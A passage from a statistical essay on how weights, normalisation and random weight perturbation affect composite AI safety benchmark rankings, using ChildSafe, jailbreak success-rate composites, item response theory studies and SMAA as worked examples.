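In the linear case, the share Sᵢ is the squared correlation between dimension i and the composite y. Because y is a weighted sum, Cov(y, xᵢ) includes the covariance of dimension i with every other dimension, each multiplied by that other dimension's weight. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, only dimension i's own term remains, and Sᵢ = wᵢ²Var(xᵢ) / Σwₜ²Var(xₜ). Doubling the standard deviation of a dimension's scores then has the same effect on its share as doubling its weight.

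Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the index and each of the others for 1.6%. The dean could fix this by standardising the scores to equal variances. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each accounts for 66% of the variance and publications for only 23%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because correlated dimensions contain some of the same information.

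Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six real indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for life expectancy and for income. But each of the four indicators accounted for around 80% of the variance in the index, because countries that do well on one usually do well on the others. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some components were negatively correlated. Two components had the same weight of two sevenths, but one accounted for about two thirds of the variance and the other for less than a tenth.

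They also looked for weights that would give each component its stated importance, using the linear version of the measure. Only one of the five indices they tried, the Sustainable Society Index, had a solution with positive weights. The other four needed at least one negative weight, which would make a better result on that component lower the total. In such cases a developer can't achieve the intended balance just by adjusting the weights.

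The table below applies these ideas to ChildSafe, using the averaged weights and the rounded scores. The last column shows another measure, wᵢCov(y, xᵢ)/Var(y), which Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968 for educational tests. Its values across the dimensions always add up to 100%.

| Dimension | Average weight | Weight × range | Squared correlation with composite | Covariance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
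| Content appropriateness | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Privacy protection | 0.1375 | 0.032 | 0.39 | 24% |
| Manipulation resistance | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.92 | 23% |
| Boundary respect | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.14 | −7% |
| Social influence | 0.125 | 0.014 | 0.63 | 11% |
| Emotional safety | 0.1375 | 0.008 | 0.67 | 7% |
| Long-term impact | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.63 | 8% |
| Developmental sensitivity | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.89 | 4% |
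| Educational impact | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.52 | 2% |

Four models are far too few for reliable correlations, but the table shows a weakness of the squared correlation. Developmental sensitivity can move the composites by only 0.003, yet its squared correlation is 0.89, the second highest, because the models differ on it in much the same pattern as on the composite. The squared correlation therefore measures how well a dimension predicts the composite, not how much it contributes.

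Paruolo and colleagues reject the covariance share because it can be negative, which a share of variance cannot be. But the negative value seems useful for a safety ranking. Boundary respect has a covariance share of −7% because Gemini leads on it but has a low composite score, so the dimension narrows gaps that the others create. The weighted differences in the first formula are enough to explain why one model ranks above another.

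### Counting the same thing twice

When two dimensions measure the same behaviour, that behaviour gets the weight of both. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models on plain harmful requests, then on the same requests wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. For readers who want one number, Pal combined four sub-scores:

- the success rate of the wrapped requests
- the rise in the success rate from plain to wrapped requests
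- the share of replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied
- the gap in success between cybercrime requests and those related to weapons of mass destruction

The first two dimensions, the attack success rate (ASR) on wrapped requests and its rise from plain requests, have a correlation of 0.996. This is mostly because the rise is the wrapped rate minus the plain rate, and the plain rate was never above 16.8%. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, complied with 41.0% of wrapped requests and 6.0% of plain ones, a rise of 35.0 points. It scores about 49 for the success rate and 47 for the rise on Pal's scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Pal acknowledges that the composite "counts ASR twice" and offers it only as a description.

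The success rate therefore has about half the weight instead of a quarter, and can account for an even larger share of the variance. Suppose an ordinary average has four equally weighted scores with equal variances. If the scores are uncorrelated, each accounts for 25% of the average's variance. If two are identical and the others are uncorrelated, the duplicated score has double the weight and so contributes four times as much variance as each of the others. It then accounts for 4/(4 + 1 + 1) = 67% of the variance, and the other two for 17% each.

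Two scores can be highly correlated without counting the same thing twice. Models that protect privacy well might also resist manipulation well because their developers worked hard on both. Privacy failures and manipulation would still harm users in different ways, so a benchmark could reasonably count both. The double-counting objection applies when a second score adds no information about a separate harm, as with Pal's rise in the success rate.

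### Scores that depend on the other models

Pal rescaled each sub-score to a range of 0 to 100 by min-max normalisation, which gives the best model in the pool 100 and the worst 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a composite of 100 because it was the best in the pool on all four sub-scores, even though 9.4% of the wrapped requests succeeded against it.

Adding or removing a model can change every other model's score. Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest success rate for wrapped requests, 70.8%. Without it, the highest rate would be 65.6%, and Mixtral's score on this measure would fall from 49 to 44 with no change in its behaviour.

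The order of two models can change as well. In an invented example with two equally weighted dimensions, three models have these scores:

| Model | Privacy | Manipulation resistance | Min-max composite | Min-max composite after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Model A ranks above B until a fourth model, D, joins with a privacy score of 0.10 and a manipulation score of 0.65. The privacy scale now runs from 0.10 to 0.90, so B's deficit of 0.10 on privacy shrinks from half the scale to an eighth of it, and B overtakes A. Their original scores have not changed, and A still has the higher average on those, at 0.80 to B's 0.775.

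Min-max normalisation has the advantage of making every dimension's range 1, so the most a dimension can separate two models is exactly its weight. In ChildSafe, however, a difference of 0.02 on educational impact would then add 0.10 to the gap in the composite, almost as much as the 0.125 from a difference of 0.33 on content. A difference too small to matter to a child could therefore decide a model's place in the ranking.

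Standardising also makes each model's score depend on the mean and variance of the pool. Paruolo and colleagues add that it works less well when a few units have extreme scores, and makes successive editions of an index harder to compare. A fixed scale, such as the share of conversations without a privacy leak, avoids the dependence on other models, but dimensions with little spread then have little influence, whatever their weights.

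### How many things safety benchmarks measure

Researchers have begun using item response theory, a method from educational testing, to test whether safety benchmarks measure separate things or mostly duplicate each other. The method models the chance that a test-taker passes a question as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Researchers estimate θ, a and b from a table of who passed which question, and if one ability per test-taker doesn't fit the table well, they try several.

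In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, in a project supported by the UK AI Security Institute. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

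The three factors are named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so averaging them comes close to counting the same thing twice. Both have a strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

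It is less certain that there are three factors than that there is more than one. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors, and the authors treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The three groups of benchmarks also match how the answers were graded. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the refusal group, simple text matching graded both in the contextual harm group, and smaller trained scoring models graded the other two. Some of the apparent structure could therefore come from the graders.

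*BenchMIRT* (2026), a similar analysis by the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, covers 100 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and 16 benchmarks, ten for safety and six for reasoning. Without using these categories, the analysis found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning. Most of the jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks followed the safety dimension closely.

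Scores on BBQ, the test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and only −0.06 with the safety dimension. Ai2 suggests that a model may do badly on BBQ partly because it misunderstands the questions. BBQ makes up a fifth of the HELM Safety score, so a model could rise in that ranking by getting better at reading comprehension. The models in Ai2's analysis all date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might show a different pattern.

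The two studies found different numbers of dimensions partly because they used different benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning tests, so they could not find a separate reasoning factor. Neither study can detect a kind of safety on which all the models perform equally, because both examine only differences between models.

Even a single benchmark can mix several behaviours. About a quarter of HarmBench's questions (100) ask a model to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues found that models' results on these questions correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with their results on the other two types, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. They argue that reproducing a song lyric depends largely on what a model memorised in training, while declining to help with a cyberattack depends on whether it recognises harm. Ai2 also found that the copyright questions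 were much less aligned with safety than the rest of HarmBench.

Results from item response theory need some caution when the test-takers are AI models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data the standard methods were designed for. Exams usually have thousands of test-takers, while these studies have thousands of questions and at most a couple of hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how much this matters by fitting their statistical model separately to two halves of the pool of AI models. On AdvBench, the 25 questions that best separated the models in one half kept only 28% of their estimated separating power in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

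### Equal, expert or data-derived weights

Giving every benchmark equal weight can still favour one aim if several benchmarks test it. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied were designed to test refusal of harmful requests, so a plain average would put 62.5% of the weight on that aim. Averaging within the three factors first, then across them, would reduce the duplication, but it would require judging that the three factors matter equally. Supporters of equal weights usually argue that they are simple and transparent, since anyone can check the calculation and a developer can't quietly adjust the weights until a favoured model comes first.

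Expert weights can reflect knowledge that equal weights ignore. In ChildSafe, the weight on emotional safety falls from 0.25 for the youngest group to 0.05 for the oldest, while the weight on manipulation resistance rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The main risks plausibly change with age in this way, but the exact numbers are harder to defend. Murali and colleagues say they based them on "developmental risk priorities", citing research on children's online safety, but don't explain how they got from those priorities to 0.25. The first version of the paper used 0.20 for the same weight.

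Asking experts more systematically does not solve the problem. In budget allocation, a common method, each expert divides 100 tokens among the dimensions by importance. Paruolo and colleagues object that the formula uses these answers as exchange rates between dimensions, which the experts were never asked about. An expert who gives educational impact ten tokens probably expects it to have more than a negligible effect on the ranking.

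Weights can also come from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This favours dimensions on which models differ a lot, whether or not those dimensions matter to users. With the four ChildSafe models, it gives boundary respect a negative weight, because Gemini scores highest on that dimension and lowest on several others. A model would then lose points for respecting boundaries better. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are not widely used because they are hard to interpret.

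Data alone can't settle the weights, as the trade-off between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard shows. Suppose a developer makes a model more cautious, which raises its scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third refusal benchmark by 0.10 each and lowers its OR-Bench-Hard score by 0.20. The plain average of all eight benchmarks rises by (0.30 − 0.20)/8 = 0.0125, but an average that counted OR-Bench-Hard twice would fall. Whether the model has improved depends on how many harmless questions it is worth refusing to prevent one harmful answer, and that number might reasonably differ between a medical helpline and a children's toy.

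Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that it rewarded refusals, like the other benchmarks. The average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard then became much more consistent, and 25 well-chosen questions reproduced the models' order almost perfectly. But that average measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would get the top score. Statistical consistency is a poor reason to prefer one set of weights when the goals conflict.

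Weights affect the ranking less when the dimensions are highly correlated. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the average correlation between indicators was 0.74, so most reasonable weightings would give similar rankings. The average correlation was much lower, at 0.10, between abilities on the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. They recommend that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any combined score. Publishing each dimension's weight times its range would also show readers which dimensions can change the order.

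## How a weight perturbation test works

A weight perturbation test recomputes a ranking under many randomly changed sets of weights and counts how often the order changes. The models' dimension scores stay fixed, so the test needs no new conversations and takes a few seconds on a laptop. The steps are:

1. Fix the table of dimension scores, with one row per model.
2. Draw a random set of weights.
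3. Compute every model's composite with those weights.
4. Rank the models and record the order.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually between 1,000 and 10,000 times.
6. Summarise the recorded rankings, for example by the share in which the original leader stays first.

In the earlier example, model A scores 0.90 on privacy and 0.60 on manipulation resistance, and model B scores 0.70 and 0.85. With weights of 2 and 1, A leads 0.80 to 0.75. If the first draw multiplies the privacy weight by 0.6 and the manipulation weight by 1.3, the weights become 1.2 and 1.3, or 48% and 52% of the total. A now gets 0.744 and B gets 0.778, so the tester records a reversal and draws again.

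### Where the method comes from

Decision analysts developed this method to help groups choose between options such as factory sites. *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) traces the earliest version to 1973. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen designed the best-known form, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), for groups whose members do not state their preferences (*SMAA*, 1998). The analyst works out which weights would make each option win, instead of asking the members for weights and computing a winner.

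SMAA gives three results for each option. The acceptability index is the share of weightings under which the option comes first. The central weight vector is the average of those weightings and represents the priorities of a typical supporter. For models A and B, if every split of the weight is equally likely, A's typical supporter puts 78% of the weight on privacy and B's puts 28%. The confidence factor is the probability that the option comes first with its central weights once the analyst allows for errors in the scores. Most tests of safety rankings skip this step and treat the scores as exact.

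An index that counts only first places can favour extreme options. A model with one excellent score and several terrible ones might rank first in 30% of weightings and last in most of the others. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) therefore extends the analysis to every rank, which makes it easier to find good compromises.

The OECD handbook on composite indicators recommends the same kind of simulation for country indices, but varies other choices along with the weights. In its worked example, an index of countries' technological achievement, each run randomly picks a way to fill in missing data, a normalisation method, an indicator to leave out (or none), an aggregation formula, a weighting scheme and one of 20 experts to supply the weights. The handbook varies these together because they can interact. A test that changes only the weights of a safety benchmark can miss these interactions,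 as well as rank swaps caused by the formula alone, such as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 under the harmonic mean.

The handbook then calculates how much of the variation in a country's rank comes from each choice. It uses the same ratio of variances that Paruolo and colleagues used to measure a dimension's influence, with the rank in place of the composite score. A benchmark developer could use the results to learn whether the weights or the formula deserve more attention.

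### Ways to draw the weights

The test result depends heavily on how the tester draws the weights. The table below shows how often B overtakes A under four methods, starting from weights of two thirds and one third. The values are exact and contain no simulation error.

| Method | Setting | Draws in which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|
| Relative noise | Multiply each weight by a factor from 0.5 to 1.5 | 15% |
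| Absolute noise | Add between −0.2 and 0.2 to each weight | 10% |
| Dirichlet centred on the chosen weights | Concentration of 30 | 10% |
| Flat Dirichlet | None | 56% |

A statement that a ranking is "90% stable" therefore means little without the method and the size of the changes.

#### Relative noise

Relative noise multiplies each weight by its own random factor, usually between 1 − r and 1 + r. It suits a tester who thinks the chosen weights are roughly right and wants to know whether small errors in them matter. A weight of zero stays at zero and a small weight stays small, so relative noise cannot test the decision to give a dimension little or no weight.

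*ABAQUS* (2026), an index of how well resourced the world's languages are, applies this method to six weights, with factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and 1,000 draws. Among the 518 languages that score between 10 and 20, the rankings from random draws have an average correlation of 0.87 with the original ranking. Equal weights, which many people would consider a reasonable alternative, give a correlation of only 0.22.

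#### Absolute noise

Absolute noise adds a random amount to each weight, drawn from the same range for all of them. It suits a tester who is equally unsure of every weight in percentage points. Murali and colleagues tested ChildSafe this way, with 10,000 draws and noise between −0.1 and 0.1. ChildSafe's largest weight is 0.25 and its smallest is 0.05, so the noise can change the largest by up to 40% and the smallest by up to 200%.

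Noise of this size makes a weight of 0.05 negative in a quarter of draws. A model would then lose points for doing better on that dimension. Testers can avoid this by setting negative weights to zero or drawing again. These fixes give different distributions of weights, so a paper should state which one it used.

#### A Dirichlet centred on the chosen weights

A Dirichlet distribution produces sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1, which removes the problem of negative weights. The tester centres it on the chosen weights and picks a concentration c. A higher concentration keeps the draws closer to the centre. If the chosen weight is w, the standard deviation of the drawn weight is:

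√(w(1 − w)/(c + 1))

With c = 100, the standard deviation is 0.04 for a weight of 0.20 and about 0.02 for a weight of 0.05. Small weights therefore vary less than large ones in absolute terms, but more in proportion to their size.

This method is useful when you have some evidence of how uncertain the weights are. Suppose an expert panel gives privacy an average weight of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between members. Solving the formula for c gives 0.20 × 0.80/0.08² − 1 = 24. The test then shows how much the ranking would vary if different members of a similar panel had set the weights. The OECD handbook does this more directly by drawing one real expert's weights in each run, which also preserves any tendency for experts who favour one dimension to give less weight to another.

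#### A flat Dirichlet

A flat Dirichlet distribution makes every set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 equally likely, regardless of the chosen weights. Sampling from it measures the share of all possible weightings that produce a given order. For n dimensions, Tervonen draws n − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and uses the gaps between neighbours (including 0 and 1 at the ends) as the weights.

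Dividing n uniform random numbers by their sum gives weights that bunch around equality. With two dimensions, the first gets less than a quarter of the weight in only 17% of these draws, compared with 25% of flat draws. This method will therefore usually make a ranking that holds under equal weights look more stable than a flat draw would.

The number of dimensions also affects how often a flat draw concentrates weight on one dimension. With three dimensions, one of them gets more than half the weight in 75% of draws. With nine, as in ChildSafe, one does in only 3.5% of draws, and any particular dimension does in only 0.4%. A flat test of ChildSafe therefore rarely includes the weights of a parent who cares mostly about privacy, although it can in principle draw any weighting.

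A flat draw also gives more total weight, on average, to anything a benchmark measures with several dimensions. Tervonen describes a study of elevator systems for a high-rise building, with ten options and six criteria. Four of the criteria measured waiting and journey times and were strongly correlated, so flat weights would have put an average of two thirds of the total weight on passengers' time. The analysts therefore set a minimum weight of 0.1 each for cost and floor area. Similarly, if a safety benchmark with nine dimensions splits privacy into two, the average weight on privacy in a flat test rises from one ninth to one fifth.

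Constraints of this kind can also express partial agreement. A panel might agree that privacy matters more than educational impact without agreeing on how much more. The tester can then discard every draw that doesn't give privacy the larger weight. If the panel can rank all the dimensions by importance, the tester can instead sort each set of drawn weights into that order, which gives the same distribution without discarding any draws.

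#### How the choice can decide the verdict

Baweja (2026), in *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, compared weights drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution with weights drawn closer to equal. The score rates simulated systems for positioning, navigation and timing (PNT), such as satellite receivers, on seven dimensions. Baweja ranked seven designs under normal operation and four kinds of attack, with 2,000 draws for each of the five conditions. Before running the test, Baweja decided that stability under near-equal weights would require the same design to win at least 95% of the time.

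The usual winner came first in 94.7% of flat draws and 99.6% of near-equal draws, so the ranking just missed the threshold with the first method and easily passed it with the second. Both figures combine results from normal operation and from attacks. With flat weights, the winner changed in 22% of draws in normal operation, but only about 1% in each attack. One design was much better than the rest under attack, so its lead there hardly depended on the weights. A buyer who saw only the combined figure would not know that the choice for normal operation was much closer.

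### Ways to summarise the draws

Papers use several summaries, and they can give quite different impressions of the same simulation:

- the share of draws in which the whole order stays the same
- the share in which the same model comes first
- the flip probability, which is the share of draws in which two given models change order
- the mean Kendall's tau between the drawn rankings and the original
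- the average rank shift, which is the average number of places that models move
- the probability that each model takes each rank

The following table applies some of these to three invented tests of four models. In the first test, only the top two models swap places, in 30% of draws. In the second, only the bottom two swap, also in 30% of draws. In the third, the last model moves to first place in 10% of draws, pushing the others down by one.

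| Summary | Top two swap | Bottom two swap | Last jumps to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order unchanged | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Same leader | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| Mean Kendall's tau | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average rank shift | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Mean tau and the average rank shift are identical in all three tests. The share with the same leader suits a parent who wants only the safest model, but it is of little use to a regulator who wants to know whether a particular model is safer than a competitor in third place. The flip probability of the two models is better for that comparison.

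The strictest summary is the share of draws in which the whole order stays the same, which Murali and colleagues report for ChildSafe. This share tends to fall as a benchmark adds models, because one swap anywhere counts as a failure. If a ranking contains ten close pairs, and each swaps independently in 5% of draws, the whole order stays the same in 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of draws. The share is therefore a poor way to compare the stability of a four-model benchmark with that of a fifty-model one.

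Mean tau has a simple relationship with the flip probabilities. Without ties, tau for one draw is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that change order. Averaging over the draws gives:

mean tau = 1 − 2 × (average flip probability over all pairs)

In Baweja's test, rankings under flat Dirichlet weights had a mean tau of 0.90 with the equal-weight ranking, so on average about 5% of the 21 pairs, or roughly one pair per draw, changed order. This average includes pairs that can hardly ever swap, such as the best and worst designs. Despite the high mean, one design, a basic satellite receiver that claimed every protective technique on paper, ranged from first to fifth across the weights and conditions.

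The probability of each rank gives the fullest picture of the individual models. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, used SMAA to produce a table of these probabilities for the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries on their AI capacity. Each cell gives the probability that the country in that row takes the position in that column. Campello and colleagues then built a new ranking from these probabilities, so that it did not rest on one fixed set of weights. A table of rank probabilities does not show which models swap with which, so the flip probabilities are still needed.

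#### Simulation error

Random draws give only an estimate of each share. If the true share is p and the tester makes N independent draws, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is largest when p is 0.5. With 10,000 draws, that maximum is 0.005, so a 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point either way. For a share of 94%, it extends about half a point either way.

Tervonen's rule for choosing the number of draws gives 9,604 for an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of dimensions. If no reversal occurs in 10,000 draws, the flip probability is probably below 0.03%, because a higher value would have produced at least one reversal more than 95% of the time. More draws reduce this simulation error but not the sampling error in the dimension scores.

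### What the scores show without simulation

For two models, simple formulas can often replace the simulation, and testers can also use them to check its code. Below, A is the model that leads under the original weights, B is the other model, and d is A's score minus B's score on a dimension.

#### Dominance

Model A's lead over model B in the composite is the sum of the differences between their scores on each dimension, each multiplied by that dimension's weight. If A scores at least as well as B on every dimension and no weight is negative, no term in this sum is negative, so B cannot rank ahead of A. B can tie only if all the weight falls on dimensions where the two scores are equal.

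In ChildSafe, GPT-5 dominates DeepSeek because it scores higher on every dimension. Its smallest lead is 0.01, on boundary respect, so it leads by at least 0.01 under any non-negative weights that sum to 1. It doesn't dominate Claude Sonnet 4, which comes first if privacy gets all the weight. Whenever two models each beat the other on at least one dimension, either can be put ahead by giving all the weight to a dimension where it scores higher. A strict lead therefore holds under every non-negative weighting only if the leading model dominates the other.

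Dominance protects the order of two models only when no weight is negative. Absolute noise can make weights negative, so a simulation that uses it can reverse even a dominated pair if the tester does not deal with them. Any reversal of GPT-5 and DeepSeek in a test of ChildSafe would point to negative weights or a bug. GPT-5 might also lose its dominance in a new set of conversations, because its lead of 0.01 on boundary respect is within the sampling error.

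#### How much relative noise a lead can survive

For relative noise, it is possible to calculate a level below which two models cannot swap. Let G be A's original lead and T the total weighted difference, ignoring signs:

G = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

T = w₁|d₁| + w₂|d₂| + … + wₙ|dₙ|

The noise multiplies each weight wᵢ by 1 + eᵢ, where eᵢ lies between −r and r. A's new lead is G plus the sum of all the terms eᵢwᵢdᵢ. The worst case for A is that every weight on a dimension where it leads falls by the fraction r, while every weight on a dimension where it trails rises by r. Each term then reduces the lead by r × wᵢ|dᵢ|, and the new lead is G − rT. A therefore stays ahead as long as:

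r < G/T

Rescaling the new weights to sum to 1 makes no difference, because it divides both models' composites by the same number.

For models A and B, the weighted differences are 2/3 × 0.20 = 0.133 on privacy and 1/3 × (−0.25) = −0.083 on manipulation resistance. That gives G = 0.050 and T = 0.217, so relative noise below G/T, about 23%, cannot reverse their order. At that limit, the worst case reduces privacy's share of the total weight to five ninths, and the models tie. If A dominates B, G and T are equal and the limit is 100%, above which weights can become negative.

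A tester can extend this to a full ranking by calculating G/T for each pair of neighbours and taking the smallest value. Checking neighbours is enough because the order holds as long as every model stays ahead of the one just below it. In ChildSafe, using weights averaged over the age groups, the limit is about 18% for the closest pair, Gemini and DeepSeek.

No swap can occur below the limit, and swaps may remain rare well above it. Just above the limit, a swap requires almost every weight to move close to its extreme in the unfavourable direction, which is unlikely when there are many dimensions. Publishing the limit and the flip probability at some larger noise level would show readers where swaps become possible and how common they are at that larger level.

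Absolute noise has a similar limit. If the noise changes each weight by at most e, A's lead shrinks by at most e times the sum of the absolute differences. A therefore stays ahead while e is below G/(|d₁| + … + |dₙ|), which is 0.05/0.45 ≈ 0.11 for models A and B.

#### The exact flip probability under a flat Dirichlet

There is also an exact formula for the flip probability under a flat Dirichlet when the leader trails on only one dimension. Suppose A trails by a on that dimension and leads by d₁ to dₖ on the others. The probability that a random weighting puts B ahead is:

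P = a/(a + d₁) × a/(a + d₂) × … × a/(a + dₖ)

The proof uses exponential random variables, which are positive random numbers that exceed t with probability e^(−t). Drawing one for each dimension and dividing them all by their sum gives a flat Dirichlet draw. The division doesn't change which model scores higher, so the proof can use the exponential variables directly as weights.

Let E₀ be the weight on the dimension where A trails, and E₁ to Eₖ the weights on those where it leads. B overtakes A when:

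aE₀ > d₁E₁ + d₂E₂ + … + dₖEₖ

For given values of E₁ to Eₖ, this happens if E₀ exceeds (d₁E₁ + … + dₖEₖ)/a. By the definition of an exponential variable, the probability is:

e^(−d₁E₁/a) × e^(−d₂E₂/a) × … × e^(−dₖEₖ/a)

The last step is to average over E₁ to Eₖ. Because they are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. For any s ≥ 0, the average of e^(−sE) is the integral of e^(−st) × e^(−t) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + s). Setting s = dᵢ/a gives 1/(1 + dᵢ/a) = a/(a + dᵢ) for each dimension, as in the formula.

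We can check this with models A and B. A trails B by 0.25 on one dimension and leads by 0.20 on the other, privacy, so the flip probability is 0.25/0.45 = 5/9, or about 56%. Calculating it directly gives the same answer. With two dimensions, a flat draw makes privacy's share of the weight equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and B leads whenever that share is below 5/9.

A tie on a dimension multiplies the flip probability by 1, so it has no effect. A lead as large as the deficit halves the probability. Several small leads reduce the probability more than one large lead with the same total. For example, suppose A trails by 0.05 on one dimension. If it leads by 0.10 on one other dimension and ties on the rest, the flip probability is 0.05/0.15 = 33%. If it leads by 0.02 on each of five other dimensions, the probability is (0.05/0.07)⁵ = 19%. A's composite lead under equal weights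 is the same in both cases, so the size of a lead in a published ranking does not determine how likely it is to survive a change of weights.

GPT-5 trails Claude only on privacy, so the formula applies to ChildSafe's top two models. It gives a flip probability of about 6%. If the leader is ahead on only one dimension, the tester can swap the two models in the formula and subtract the result from 1.

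When A trails on several dimensions by different amounts a₁ to aₘ, the flip probability is a sum with one term for each deficit. To get the term for aⱼ, the tester computes the product above with aⱼ in place of a, then multiplies it by aⱼ/(aⱼ − aₗ) for every other deficit aₗ. If two deficits are equal, as often happens with rounded scores, the formula divides by zero, and simulation is easier.

### When a ranking looks more stable than it is

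Kendall's tau can make a ranking look stable partly because it includes many models. With m models, reversing one pair lowers tau by 4/(m(m − 1)), which is 0.33 for four models, 0.095 for seven and 0.011 for twenty. If a ranking counts as "stable" when tau is above 0.9, a single comparison of four models allows no reversed pairs, while one of twenty models allows nine. Averaging tau over many weight draws hides these steps, but each reversed pair still lowers tau by the same amount within its draw. The average number of reversed pairs, which is (1 − mean tau)/2 times the number of pairs, is easier to interpret.

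Another problem is that the top and bottom ranks tend to look stable in almost any test, because models there can move in only one direction, while a model in the middle can move either way. If every pair of neighbours is equally close and swaps in 10% of draws, the top model moves in about 10% of draws, but a model in the middle moves in nearly 20% because it has two neighbours to swap with.

Singh (2026) measured this effect in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey published in August. Singh scored 21 designs for attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text to each other, on efficiency, expressiveness and interpretability, then randomly changed every score by −1, 0 or +1 and recorded how often each design moved by more than one place. With equal weights, the three designs tied at the bottom moved that far in 37% of draws, compared with roughly 65% to 80% for those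 in the middle. This looks like evidence that the bottom of the ranking is reliable.

To check, Singh ran the same test on imaginary designs with random scores, drawn from the values that occurred on each scale. This null model shows what the test would produce if the scores carried no information. At rank 1, the imaginary designs moved by more than one place in 33% to 36% of draws, depending on the weights, compared with 70% to 78% in the middle ranks and 28% to 29% at rank 21. Random scores reproduced the pattern of stable ends and an unstable middle, so the pattern was not evidence that the original scores were reliable.

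Singh varied the scores rather than the weights, but the limits on movement at the ends of a ranking are the same. The null model may overstate the role of these limits. Adding three random scores produces many middling totals and few extreme ones, so even the imaginary designs at the ends will often have wider gaps between them. A wide gap is a genuine reason for a rank to be stable, but the null model cannot separate its effect from that of the limits.

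Safety evaluations show the same pattern. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under several combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The ranks of the six most stable models had standard deviations of at most 0.78 places. The other seven models had average ranks from 5.9 to 10.5, with standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57 places. Some of that difference would probably appear even with random scores.

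*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) has stronger evidence that the top and bottom of a ranking are stable, because it measured how often pairs of models changed order. It scored six models with 12 versions of the instructions to an AI judge. The safest and least safe models had reversal rates of at most 1%, and the reversals were concentrated among the four models between them. The first and second models in a ranking can swap as easily as the third and fourth if their scores are equally close, so low reversal rates at the ends suggest real gaps between the models.

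## Recalculating the ChildSafe stability result

Murali and colleagues added uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to ChildSafe's weights in 10,000 trials. The ranking (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1) stayed the same in 94% of them. They also describe the noise as ±10%, which most readers will take to mean a tenth of each weight.

Those are two different tests. Noise of a tenth of the weight moves a weight of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.22, while noise of ±0.1 moves it to between 0.10 and 0.30. For a weight of 0.05, the first range is 0.045 to 0.055 and the second is −0.05 to 0.15. The two descriptions agree only if "10%" means ten percentage points of the total weight.

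The calculations below approximate both tests with the rounded scores, pooled across ages, and the revised paper's weights, averaged over the four age groups.

### Noise of a tenth of each weight

The table shows where two of the leads come from. Each weighted column multiplies the difference between two models' scores by the dimension's weight.

| Dimension | Average weight | GPT-5 minus Claude | Weighted | Gemini minus DeepSeek | Weighted |
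|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content appropriateness | 0.125 | +0.01 | +0.0013 | −0.26 | −0.0325 |
| Boundary respect | 0.125 | +0.02 | +0.0025 | +0.11 | +0.0138 |
| Educational impact | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.0020 |
| Social influence | 0.125 | +0.05 | +0.0063 | −0.04 | −0.0050 |
| Emotional safety | 0.1375 | +0.04 | +0.0055 | +0.02 | +0.0028 |
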